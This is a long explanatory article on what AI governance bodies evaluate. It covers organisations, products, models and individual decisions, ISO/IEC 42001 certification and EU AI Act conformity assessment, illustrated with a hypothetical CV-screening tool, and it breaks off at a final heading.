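# What AI governance bodies evaluate: organisations, products, models and individual decisions

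## What exactly is being evaluated when an AI system is assessed?

In governance, AI evaluation means checking or measuring artificial intelligence and reporting the result to others who have to rely on it. Certification companies audit how an organisation manages its AI. Regulators and the assessors they designate check whether software products comply with the law. Government institutes test what the underlying models can do. Courts and data protection authorities review decisions about a particular person that a machine made or helped to make. Any of these bodies might report having "assessed an AI system", though the work could range from reading meeting minutes to running ten thousand prompts through a model.

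People often use auditing, impact assessment, red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults), evaluation and assurance interchangeably, as Bogen (2025) observes in *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology in Washington. Researchers who have tried to define the terms disagree about which is the broadest. Xia and Zhu (2024), in *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety*, use "evaluation" as the umbrella term for testing, verification and impact assessment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the companies that build the most advanced models, uses "assessment" as the umbrella term and treats evaluation as one part of it. The choice of word matters much less than what the verdict is about, and the surest way to find that out is to break the evaluation into its parts.

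### A hiring tool as the example

In a hypothetical but fairly ordinary case, a large AI developer sells access to a general-purpose language model. A software vendor buys access and uses the model to build a hiring tool. The tool sends the model the text of each CV with the job description and instructions, receives a score from 0 to 100 with a few lines of reasons, and shows the recruiter a ranked list. An employer buys the tool and sets it to hide everyone who scores below 60. An applicant scores 54 and receives a rejection email the next morning.

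### The five parts of an evaluation

Every evaluation of this tool, or of anything around it, has an object, a criterion, evidence, an assessor and a consequence. Most of the terms for these come from the standard *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020). The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission wrote it for goods, services and organisations of every kind, not specifically for AI. Its central term, conformity assessment, means demonstrating that specified requirements are fulfilled, or that they are not.

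The **object** of an assessment is the thing the verdict is about. ISO/IEC defines it as the "entity to which specified requirements apply", and its examples include products, processes, services, data, designs, claims, persons and organisations, alone or in combination. An assessor may examine one thing to reach a verdict on another. For example, an auditor assessing how a vendor handles complaints may read a rejected applicant's file from the log without judging whether the rejection was right. The file is a sample, and the verdict concerns the complaints process. The applicant's lawyer may request the same file to assess the rejection itself.

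**The criterion** is the requirement or threshold against which the assessor judges the object. *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), distinguishes two sources of criteria. The first is the company's own claims. If the vendor advertises that its scores agree with experienced recruiters nine times out of ten, an assessor can check whether that is true, and consumer protection law offers remedies if it is false. The second is a requirement set independently of the company, such as a legal ban on discrimination. The distinction matters because a vendor that claims very little can easily pass a check of its own claims.

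Some evaluations produce a number but set no threshold, so somebody else must decide whether the number is good enough. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) treats this as a common difficulty and offers two ways around it. Evaluators can name certain failures as unacceptable however well the system does otherwise, or they can compare the system with its previous version, similar systems or human performance. For a hiring tool, the obvious comparison is with human recruiters, but this doesn't show whether the tool is good enough if the recruiters were unfair too.

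The evidence comes from several activities, and the most relevant here are tests and audits. A test determines one or more characteristics of an object by following a set procedure, for example running a thousand CVs through a CV-screening tool and counting how many it misreads. In an audit, an auditor obtains relevant information about an object and evaluates it objectively to determine how far the object meets specified requirements. ISO/IEC add that someone must define those requirements before the audit starts. A test alone is not an audit, though an auditor can use test results along with documents and interviews.

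**The assessor** may be a first, second or third party. In first-party assessment, a provider assesses the object it provides, or a person or organisation assesses itself. Second-party assessors have a user's interest in the object, like an employer who tries out a tool before buying it. Third-party assessors are independent of the provider and have no user interest. A consultant whom a vendor hires to run its internal audits is still doing first-party work if the vendor controls that work. ISO/IEC list regulators who enforce product law among their examples of second-party assessors, reasoning that they represent users.

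**The consequence** begins with a decision on whether the evidence shows that the requirements are met. If it does, the assessor can state this in an attestation. A first-party attestation is called a declaration, and a third-party attestation is called a certification. Accreditation is a third party's attestation that a certifier or laboratory is competent and impartial. Each attestation has a scope, and its issuer can suspend or withdraw it. ISO/IEC warn that the assurance "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees", and they leave the concept of legal compliance out of their vocabulary. Heavier consequences, such as a ban from the market, a fine or an order to reconsider the applicant, come from statutes and courts.

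### Four objects and an event

Assessors of AI mostly examine four things. The first is an organisation's processes: how it assigns responsibility, looks for risks, keeps records and corrects mistakes. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, applies at this level. The second is the finished product, such as a hiring tool, as the vendor sells it for a stated purpose. European law applies most of its requirements for high-risk AI at the product level, and these cover CV filtering. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing on the European Commission's draft guidelines, notes that putting a human in the loop does not by itself exempt a CV-filtering tool. The third is the model, which the developer trained and which thousands of other products may also use. The fourth is the individual decision, such as the rejection of a particular applicant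 for a job on a given date.

The division between processes and products is older than AI. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), the draft of a companion standard, has one annex for schemes that certify products, processes or services, one for schemes that certify management systems, and one for schemes that combine different types of object.

A fifth object of evaluation is an incident, which is unusual because it is an event. Suppose the vendor updates the component that extracts text from PDF files, and for nine days it scrambles the dates on every two-column CV. An investigator starts from the harm and works back through whatever contributed to it, so the findings may concern any of the other objects. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, are an example from outside AI. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) report in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest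 Link* that analysts traced the crashes partly to control software that the company had updated and deployed without adequate review, and partly to pilots who lacked training for the related errors. These causes lie in the product, the process that released it and the people around it.

### Models and systems

Of these boundaries, people most often blur the one between model and system. Singapore AISI describes the model as the core engine and the system as the complete product around it. European law makes a similar distinction. The EU's AI Act, as set out on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A recital to the Act, reproduced on the website *AI Act Documents*, adds that models are essential components of AI systems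 but "do not constitute AI systems on their own"; they need further components, such as a user interface. The Commission likewise regards an AI agent, which can act through other software, as typically a system containing at least one general-purpose model.

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds that definitions of "AI system" are well developed, while "AI model" tends to lack a clear base definition and is explained through the system it belongs to or through a subtype such as "general-purpose AI model". This makes it harder for legislators to assign different duties to the company that makes the model and the company that makes the system.

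In the hiring tool, the system includes the text extractor, the vendor's instructions to the model, the cut-off score and the screen that the recruiter sees. Changing any of these can change an outcome even if the model stays the same. Suppose the model scores one group's CVs two points lower on average. If the employer hides only applicants who score below 20, the gap may not stop anyone from getting an interview. But if the cut-off is 60 and many applicants score between 58 and 62, many people will miss out on an interview because of the gap.

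Recent research on hiring shows what a model tester can and cannot learn. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) had fourteen language models screen pairs of applications designed to reveal differences in treatment by race or gender, with more than 24,000 paired postings per model. Among OpenAI's models, the race gap was 2.12 percentage points in favour of white applicants in 2023 and 0.61 points in favour of Black applicants in 2024, and by 2026 the researchers found none. They call this large and careful study an audit, but in ISO/IEC's vocabulary it is closer to a test, since it determines a characteristic by a set procedure. Its findings apply to particular models in the researchers' own set-up, not to any vendor's tool.

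*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cautiously concludes that the direction of a model's bias may depend on how the task is framed and how the job description is worded. It reviews earlier work in which most models modestly favoured women, and contrasts this with a study of ChatGPT as a CV screener. In that study, job postings in male-dominated fields stressed leadership and technical expertise, and ChatGPT reproduced the same gendered framing when it judged candidates. In the running example, the vendor frames the task and the employer writes the job description, so someone who tests the developer's model on its own will see neither.

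Most measurement nevertheless targets the model. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of measures for AI ethics, found that 57.3% target the model, 42.6% its output, 25.4% the interaction between user and output, and 16.2% the data (a measure can target more than one). Davis and colleagues cite a figure of only 3% for the full system from the same body of work. They also searched 4,259 documents for audits of how the parts of an AI system fit together and kept 58, about seven of them on hiring. Nearly two thirds of the 58 propose or conceptualise a method rather than apply an existing one. Aerospace certifiers follow a stricter rule that evidence must come from the same level as the requirement, so a system-level fault calls for a system-level test.

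### What each assessor would ask

The table lists what five people would want to know about the hiring tool. The lawyer in the fourth row asks a question that a court or regulator decides.

| Who asks | Object | Question | Typical evidence | Typical verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management-system auditor | Organisational process | Does the vendor have procedures for finding and correcting bad scores, and do its staff follow them? | Policies, risk records, interviews, a sample of complaints | A certificate, or a list of failings to correct |
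| Product assessor | Product: this version of the tool, sold for ranking applicants | Does the tool meet the legal requirements for that use? | Technical documentation, tests of the whole tool, instructions for users | The product conforms, or it does not |
| Model tester | Model | Does the model score matched CVs differently when only the applicant's apparent race or sex changes? | Thousands of controlled runs | A measured gap with a margin of error, often with no pass mark |
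| Rejected applicant's lawyer | Individual decision | Why did my client score 54, who or what made the decision, and was it lawful? | The CV as the model received it, the score and reasons, the recruiter's actions, comparable applicants | The decision stands, the employer must reconsider, or the employer must pay |
| Incident investigator | Incident: nine days of scrambled CVs | What went wrong, and why did nobody notice sooner? | Change records, logs, interviews with staff | An account of causes, with changes to make |

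Assessments in different rows can reach different results without anyone having made an error. A vendor with an excellent complaints procedure may sell a mediocre tool. A model with no measurable race gap may receive CVs that a text extractor has garbled, in which case its scores will be sensible for the garbled text but may be wrong for the original CVs.

### The three-layer scheme and the missing decision

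For language models, much of this sorting goes back to *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023). It bases its three layers of auditing on three older practices: audits of how technology companies run their software development, the testing of computational models in computer science, and the certification of consumer products.

Governance audits examine the company that develops the model. The auditor reviews its management structures, compiles a record of how the model was developed, and maps who is responsible for what. Model audits take place after initial training, before anyone adapts the model to a particular use. They cover at least performance, robustness (how the model copes with unexpected input), information security (how easily an outsider could extract the training data) and truthfulness. Application audits examine a product built on the model,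 and consist of a functionality audit and an impact audit. The functionality audit checks whether the product's purpose is lawful and fits the uses the developer intended for the model. The impact audit tracks only how the product's outputs affect users, groups and the environment, regardless of its purpose or design, before release and continuously afterwards.

Mökander and colleagues argue that the layers provide assurance only in combination, because each produces something the others need. A model audit lists the model's limitations, and the application auditor checks whether the vendor took account of them. Logs from the application go back to the developer, and the governance auditor checks that the developer has a way to use them. They also explain that a model audit cannot settle a question like discrimination, because what counts as unjust discrimination depends on the context and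 jurisdiction, and a model without a use has neither. So the hiring tool needs its own audit, however thoroughly someone has examined the model.

In the running example, the scheme leaves two gaps. The smaller is that the governance audit covers the developer but not the vendor or the employer. Mökander and colleagues considered auditing the management of downstream companies but decided against it because it would be hard to implement with so many scattered firms building on these models. Certification of management systems partly fills this gap, since a vendor can seek its own certificate.

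The larger gap is that the scheme does not evaluate single decisions. Its impact audit covers effects on people, but only as the effects of an application across its users. Even for truthfulness, auditors are meant to evaluate a model's overall record rather than individual statements. This is reasonable for a scheme meant to find and manage the risks of a technology, but it does not help a rejected job applicant. A hiring tool can treat groups evenly and pass every layer of the audit, yet still have scored one person on a garbled CV. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) has the same gap. It lists six targets for an audit (functional, operational, human-AI interaction, safety and security, compliance, and large-scale impact), none of which is a decision about a particular person.

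*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sorts accountability into four levels with different audiences. Documentation of the system is for regulators and auditors. The explanation of a decision is for the person it affected and for whoever has to rule on their complaint. Aggregate outcomes are for the public, among others. The account of how an organisation governed the system is for the board and the regulator.

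## What does a certified AI management system prove?

A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has satisfied an outside auditor that it has a working system for managing AI in the part of its business named on the certificate. The certificate does not cover how well any of the company's models or products perform. ISO (2023) defines a management system as the set of connected parts of an organisation through which it establishes policies and objectives, and processes to achieve them. At the hiring tool's vendor, this would include the person in charge of complaints, the procedure for releasing a new version and the record of last year's risk review.

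### The seven clauses

ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023. It is voluntary and applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI. Its requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which have the same structure as ISO's standards for quality management (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001).

| Clause | What the organisation must do | What the hiring-tool vendor might show |
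|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Work out its role in relation to its AI systems, who has a stake in them, and where the management system begins and ends | A scope statement naming the CV-ranking tool |
| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities | A policy, and a named manager who reports to the chief executive |
| 6. Planning | Assess and treat risks, assess effects on people, set objectives | A risk register, an impact assessment, a target for misread CVs |
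| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and controlled documents | Training records |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans and repeat the assessments when things change | A fresh risk assessment after a change of model |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Measure results, audit itself, and have top management review the findings | Monthly error figures, an internal audit report, minutes of the review |
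| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and remove their causes | A record of what changed after applicants complained |

Clause 6 matters most to a certificate's value. The organisation sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. It then estimates the consequences of each risk for itself, individuals and society, along with the likelihood where that applies, and compares the results with its criteria. For the risks it decides to treat, it chooses controls, meaning measures that maintain or change a risk. ISO cautions that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". Designated managers then approve the plan and accept the remaining risk. The vendor could decide that misreading one CV in fifty is acceptable, record its reasons and still conform. An auditor can ask how it arrived at that figure, but the standard doesn't set one of its own.

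The AI system impact assessment is a separate exercise, because something that badly harms an applicant may do the vendor very little harm. The organisation must determine how a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies, given the technical and social setting and the applicable law. The vendor would have to consider an applicant whose CV has an unusual layout, and an employer who sets the cut-off so high that no recruiter sees most applications. The vendor must document the results and consider them in its risk assessment. It need not publish them, and no particular finding obliges it to withdraw the product.

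### Controls and the statement of applicability

Annex A of the standard lists reference controls. CertPro, a compliance firm, counts 38 of them in nine areas. The areas are policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the AI system's life cycle, data, information for users and others, the use of AI, and relations with suppliers and customers. Annex B gives guidance on implementing the controls.

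Most of the controls require an organisation to document how it does something but leave the content to the organisation. Under the control on testing, for example, it must define and document its tests and the criteria for using them, but there is no minimum score. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #10* (2024), a law firm's comparison of the standard with the European law, explains that an organisation also decides in which phases of a system's life to keep logs, as long as it keeps them while the system is in use. The AI Act, by contrast, requires high-risk systems to be able to log events throughout their lifetime, in a way that helps to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and companies must keep the logs for at least six months.

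Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* page says that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". This is right in that an organisation can leave out controls from Annex A, but it has to justify each omission. It first works out which controls its risks call for, then checks them against the annex for any necessary ones it has missed. It can also add controls of its own. It records the result in a **statement of applicability**, which lists the necessary controls and justifies what it included and excluded. A vendor that buys its model and never trains one might reasonably exclude a control on acquiring training data, but it would struggle to justify excluding one on logs. Two certified companies may therefore have rather different controls, and a customer has to read both statements to see the difference.

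### The organisation draws the boundary

The organisation also decides how much of itself to have certified. Clause 4 requires it to consider its circumstances and the requirements of interested parties, and to document the scope, but sets no minimum. If it belongs to a larger entity, "organisation" refers only to the part within the scope. The AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* confirms that a single department can qualify. It adds that a newly formed company may be able to seek certification before it is fully operational, if it can show evidence of suitable procedures, policies and governance structures. An auditor may then have very little actual practice to examine.

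Certificates vary a good deal in scope. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has one that covers four services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. IBM's covers the management system for its Granite language models (Gauthier and Leist, *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*). *Customer Guidance and Gap Analysis ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2025), which the certifier ISOQAR wrote for its clients, recommends that the scope statement give the organisation's role, its activities and their boundaries, and refer to the statement of applicability. The scope statement is the first thing to ask for when a company is described as "ISO 42001 certified".

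### From application to renewal

Private certification bodies, not ISO, do the audits and issue the certificates, and national accreditation bodies check the certifiers. The general procedure comes from ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for certifiers of all kinds of management systems.

Certification begins with an application. The certifier reviews the proposed scope, picks a team and works out how many days the audit needs. Before the audit, it must ask whether the client has any confidential information it cannot show, such as source code, raw data or records of whether controls work. The certifier then judges whether it can do an adequate audit without this material. If not, the audit has to wait until the client arranges access. Otherwise the audit goes ahead, and no rule requires the certificate to mention what the client withheld.

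In stage 1, the auditors mainly read documents: the scope, the policy, the risk criteria, the statement of applicability, the impact assessments and the company's internal audits. They use these to decide whether the system is complete enough on paper to justify a full audit. In stage 2, they check whether the company does what the documents describe. They normally visit the company, though they can do some of the work remotely. They interview staff, watch procedures and trace samples through the records. At the hiring-tool vendor, they might pick a release from March and ask for its risk assessment, its test results and the name of the person who approved it, then check that the approval came before the release.

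An audit that checks only a sample of records can miss problems. Suppose the vendor handled 400 complaints last year and mishandled 20 of them. An auditor who reads 20 files at random has about a 35% chance of finding none of the mishandled ones, and would have to read about 55 to reduce that chance to 5%. Auditors often choose files by judgement instead, which may work better if they know where trouble tends to occur, but then nobody can calculate the chance of missing a problem. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires auditors to tell the client at the closing meeting that sampling leaves some uncertainty.

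A failure to meet a requirement is a nonconformity. It is major if it affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results, and otherwise minor. A missing training record would normally be minor, while a year without any internal audit would probably be major. Before certifying a company, the certifier must verify that the company has corrected any major nonconformities, but it can accept a plan for correcting minor ones. The Swiss certifier SQS says on its *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* page that there is a deadline for corrective measures and that a company that fails to carry them out gets no certificate. Someone who took no part in the audit makes the final decision on certification.

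The certificate normally lasts three years. At least once in each calendar year between full audits, the certifier carries out a surveillance audit of part of the management system, and it reassesses the whole system before the certificate expires. The certifier can also narrow the certificate's scope. AWS announced its certificate in November 2024 and passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. Between audits, a vendor may change its model or its instructions to the model many times, and the auditors will mostly see records of those changes at their next visit.

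Companies tend to announce only good audit results. Gauthier and Leist report that IBM's process took under three months and produced no nonconformities. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* reports that Microsoft 365 Copilot had no nonconformities for the second audit in a row. Thorough preparation may well explain these results, since both companies have long experience of compliance audits. But a company that fails has no reason to issue a press release, so these announcements are weak evidence of how hard the audit is to pass.

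### The rules for certifiers

ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) sets extra rules for certifiers of AI management systems, several of which concern independence. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. It may not do their internal audits either, even under another name such as "inspection". Its auditors may mention opportunities for improvement but may not recommend specific solutions. Certifiers may not outsource the certification work.

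Other requirements concern auditors' competence. An auditor needs an education equivalent to university level, at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, at least one year related to AI, and 24 hours of training that includes AI management system audits. Auditors also need recent experience of auditing management systems, either ten audit days or three complete audits within five years. The audit team must be able to trace signs of an incident that seriously harmed people back to the responsible part of the management system. These are sensible minimums for checking whether a vendor followed its test plan. Judging whether the plan would detect a subtle bias in a language model takes more specialised knowledge, and the certifier must ensure that someone on the team has it.

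Under the standard, the client still chooses and pays its certifier, an arrangement that ISO/IEC 17021-1 recognises as a potential threat to impartiality.

### One certificate, read closely

ServiceNow, an American company that makes workplace software and AI agents, says in a footnote to its announcement that its certificate is limited to "the Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) supporting ServiceNow AI". The scope includes agents, tools and utilities that use the company's own models and those of third parties. The certificate applies to ServiceNow "in the role of an AI producer and AI provider", under version 1.0 of its statement of applicability, dated 22 August 2025.

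This is a good scope statement because it names the role, the activities and the controlling document. It also shows that the certificate doesn't cover ServiceNow's own use of AI, such as any tool it might use to screen job applicants. The scope statement names no model version or test result. The announcement identifies the statement of applicability but doesn't reproduce it, so a reader can't tell which controls the company left out.

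So the certificate states that, based on the evidence the auditors sampled, the management system behind those AI features conformed to ISO/IEC 42001, with the controls in that version of the statement. The main text of the announcement makes a broader claim, that certification "validates that ServiceNow AI capabilities meet rigorous standards and requirements". This applies the verdict to the product, although the auditors assessed the management system. To prevent a similar confusion, ISO requires every certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services.

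Anthropic (2025) was more careful, describing its own certificate as independent validation of a framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. Anda Bologa, in a 2026 commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), adds that certification doesn't guarantee that Anthropic's Claude is safe from misuse or that Google's Gemini is free from bias. Bologa also counts OpenAI among the certified companies, but OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lists four other ISO certifications and not this one. Audits of how frontier developers handle dangerous capabilities use different criteria.

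The certificate also does not show that a company obeys the law. ISO/IEC 17021-1 states that a management system audit is not a legal compliance audit, though auditors do check whether the company has a way of identifying and meeting its legal duties. Freshfields points out that the AI Act bans emotion recognition at work in most cases, while ISO/IEC 42001 only requires the organisation to find out whether such bans exist. European standards bodies have since adopted the ISO text, and the Slovenian institute, SIST (2026), published its edition in May. Adoption alone does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. A different European standard, EN 18286, is meant to provide one for quality management.

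### Why examine the process at all?

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer made the best-known case for regulating management rather than testing the product in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). They explain that a regulator can intervene at three points. It can prescribe a technology, such as a filter on a chimney. It can limit the result, such as the amount of smoke. Or it can require companies to study their own risks and plan how to reduce them, as food-safety law does when it makes producers identify where contamination could occur.

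Prescribing a technology works best when companies are alike, since one solution suits most of them. Setting limits works when the regulator can measure the result at reasonable cost. Coglianese and Lazer argue for regulating management when neither condition holds, because companies know far more than the regulator about their own operations and can look for cheaper or better solutions. AI fits this description quite well. A hiring tool and a program that reads X-rays have few risks in common, and some harms are hard to measure from outside. AI products also change quickly. When a vendor replaces its model, last year's test results may no longer apply, but the vendor must still follow a rule about release procedures.

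There is some evidence that requiring companies to plan can work. Lori Bennear's *Are management-based regulations effective?* (2007) used data on just over 31,000 American manufacturing plants. Fourteen states required plants to review their use of toxic chemicals and plan reductions, though most did not require them to carry out the plans. Plants under these laws reduced their toxic releases more than other plants did. But the planning was a legal duty, and every plant had to report its releases to the government each year. ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, and certified companies report their results mainly internally and to their auditors.

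### Checking the checks

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, made the main opposing argument in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors can't examine everything a large organisation does, so they examine its systems of control. Organisations respond by making themselves easy to audit, with more procedures, more records and more staff to maintain them. Over time, the audit may verify that controls exist but provide less and less evidence of whether the work is any good. Power calls such audits "rituals of verification" because they reassure people whether or not they improve anything.

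ISO/IEC 42001 is open to this criticism, but Clause 9 does require the organisation to measure results, and ISO defines effectiveness partly as the extent to which the organisation achieves the results it planned. An auditor who finds that the vendor misread twice as many CVs as its target allowed, and did nothing about it, should record a nonconformity. However, the vendor chooses what to measure. If its only objective is to answer 95% of complaints within ten days, it can meet that objective every month without correcting the bad scores that applicants complain about. A good auditor would point out that this objective ignores the risks in the vendor's own assessment, but a hurried one might accept it.

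### What happened with older standards

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for anyone to have studied its effects properly, but researchers have had decades to study older management standards. The most similar is ISO 14001, which covers environmental management. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it requires policies, objectives, internal audits and improvement, but sets no limits of its own on the harm an organisation causes.

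In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash compared certified and uncertified facilities among more than 3,000 that American law regulates as major sources of air pollution. The certified facilities reduced their emissions more. The result held when they controlled for each facility's record of obeying the law and tried to correct for the possibility that facilities already on course to improve were more likely to seek certification. Such corrections are never complete, since nobody assigned certificates at random, but the study is evidence that an audited management system can improve results. The "weak swords" of the title are the certification programme's enforcement powers. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the programme relies on outside auditors, and their findings need not be published.

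Averages can hide differences between certified facilities. For *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (2011), Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann surveyed ISO 14001-certified facilities in the United States about how thoroughly they had implemented the standard, and compared the answers with environmental performance data. All the facilities had passed the same kind of audit, but some used the system every day and others kept it mostly for the auditor. Facilities that implemented the standard well had better environmental performance after certification than those that implemented it poorly, but customers could not have distinguished the two groups by their certificates alone.

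In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), David Levine and Michael Toffel studied ISO 9001, the quality management standard, in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Those that adopted the standard were more likely to survive, and the survivors grew faster in sales, employment and pay. Injury rates fell slightly, but total injury costs did not. A management system may therefore help with what the company set out to improve, but do much less about problems that affect other people.

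If AI follows the same pattern, a certificate is a modest reason to expect better management on average, but a poor guide to any particular company. Nobody appears to have tested this for ISO/IEC 42001 by comparing certified and uncertified companies. The first certificates date from 2024, so most holders have not yet completed a three-year cycle. The larger obstacle is that there is no public record of misread CVs or wrongly rejected applicants equivalent to the emissions figures that Potoski and Prakash used. The law required facilities to report those figures in the same form, whether or not they were certified.

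## What must a high-risk AI product show before it is sold in the EU?

The EU's AI Act will require companies to show that a high-risk AI system meets the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 before they can sell it in the EU. This process, called a conformity assessment, covers one product sold for a stated purpose, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the organisation behind it. Some products will need an outside assessor's agreement, but vendors of hiring tools will assess their own products. The rules apply to hiring tools from December 2027 and to AI in products such as medical devices from August 2028.

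The approach comes from EU law on physical goods such as toys and lifts. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* contrasts it with earlier European laws on digital technology, such as the General Data Protection Regulation. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system (or has it developed) and sells it under its own name. In the running example, the vendor is the provider, the employer is a deployer, and the developer of the language model supplies a component.

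The vendor must assess the tool for its intended purpose. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, defines this to include the uses described in sales material as well as in the instructions. A vendor that advertises its tool for hiring both warehouse staff and surgeons must assess it for both.

### How a product becomes high-risk

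Some systems are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as filtering job applications. Annex III of the Act lists these uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

A provider can claim an exemption if its system poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Software that only converts CVs to a common layout might qualify. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, such as a tool that scores applicants from their CVs. A provider that claims the exemption must write down its reasons before the sale and register the system in an EU database. Regulators can ask for the reasons but do not approve them in advance.

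Other systems are high-risk because of the product they belong to. Annex I lists EU product laws, including those on medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system falls into this group if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires the product to undergo third-party conformity assessment.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amendment published in July 2026 and known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Software that serves only convenience or efficiency does not count, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. For example, a program that predicts which floor of a building will be busiest for a lift would normally not be a safety component, but one that detects a person between the lift doors would be. AI in machinery can still be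 high-risk, but the Omnibus exempted it from most of the Act's requirements. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### What the provider has to show

| Article | What the provider must do | What the hiring-tool vendor might show |
|---|---|---|
| 9. Risk management | Find and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in normal use and foreseeable misuse, and test the system | An analysis of unusual CV layouts and very high cut-offs, with test results |
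| 10. Data | Use relevant, sufficiently representative data with as few errors as possible, and look for bias | A description of the test CVs and of the groups they under-represent |
| 11. Technical documentation | Write the file that demonstrates compliance, and keep it up to date | Design records, signed test reports, a plan for monitoring after sale |
| 12. Record-keeping | Build in automatic logging | Logs that link each score to a CV and a software version |
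| 13. Information for deployers | Explain the system's purpose, accuracy and known limits | Instructions that warn employers about scanned CVs |
| 14. Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | A screen on which recruiters can open hidden applications |
| 15. Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each and keep to it | Error rates, tests with damaged files, security tests |

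The Act sets no minimum score for any of these. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and under Article 9 the provider must judge the remaining risk to be acceptable. The provider must fix its metrics and thresholds before testing, so it can't choose a pass mark after seeing the results, but it sets the thresholds itself.

The provider still has less freedom than under ISO/IEC 42001, because Article 9 requires it to remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. If a better text extractor would stop the tool from misreading one CV in fifty, the provider would struggle to justify keeping the old extractor.

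A vendor that did not train its model depends on another company for part of the evidence. Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the vendor needs to comply, and the Omnibus added fines for breaking this rule. A small vendor may still not get everything it needs from a large developer. It can run its own tests for bias, but it is unlikely to see much of the model's training data.

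Article 17 also requires a quality management system. It must cover thirteen subjects, including testing, data management, incident reporting and the responsibilities of managers. Smaller companies can scale it to their size and use a simplified form for the technical documentation.

### The provider's own check

Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, part of the law firm's guide to the Act, sets out the three steps the vendor would follow. The vendor verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the tool meets the requirements. It then verifies that the tool's design and development process, and the plan for monitoring the tool after sale, match the documentation.

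A careful check can catch real faults. For example, a compliance manager might notice that the file includes a claim of good performance on two-column CVs although the test set contained none, and send it back. But someone may also sign the file when nobody has read it closely. Annex VI does not require the checker to be independent of the team that built the tool.

If the vendor is satisfied that the tool meets the requirements, it signs an EU declaration of conformity, applies the CE marking (the mark found on toys and chargers) and registers the tool in the EU database. It must keep the documentation for ten years in case an authority asks for it.

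### Which products need an outside assessor

The outside assessor is a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out third-party conformity assessment. Whether a provider needs one depends on the type of product and sometimes on whether the provider has followed harmonised standards. Once the Commission cites one of these European standards in the Official Journal, following it gives a provider a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities start by assuming the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

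| Product | Procedure | Does a notified body check it before sale? |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III systems other than biometrics, such as hiring, credit or exam tools | Annex VI | No |
| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications from the Commission | Annex VI or Annex VII | Only if the provider chooses it |
| Other biometric systems | Annex VII | Yes |
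| AI in products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts | The procedure in the product law, with the AI Act's requirements added | Usually, but some product laws allow self-assessment |

The first row covers seven of the eight areas in Annex III, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. For biometric systems, Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43 Conformity Assessment* explains that the standards that determine the choice of procedure must show that the system itself meets the Act's requirements. A standard for the provider's quality management is not enough. When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system, a market surveillance authority (a regulator that monitors products on sale) replaces the notified body.

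The last row can be confusing because AI in a product becomes high-risk only if the product law requires third-party assessment, yet some of those laws let a manufacturer assess itself if it follows harmonised standards. The Omnibus confirms that adding AI doesn't remove this option, but the manufacturer must also follow standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system. If a product falls under both annexes, the provider uses the procedure in the product law.

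### What a notified body examines

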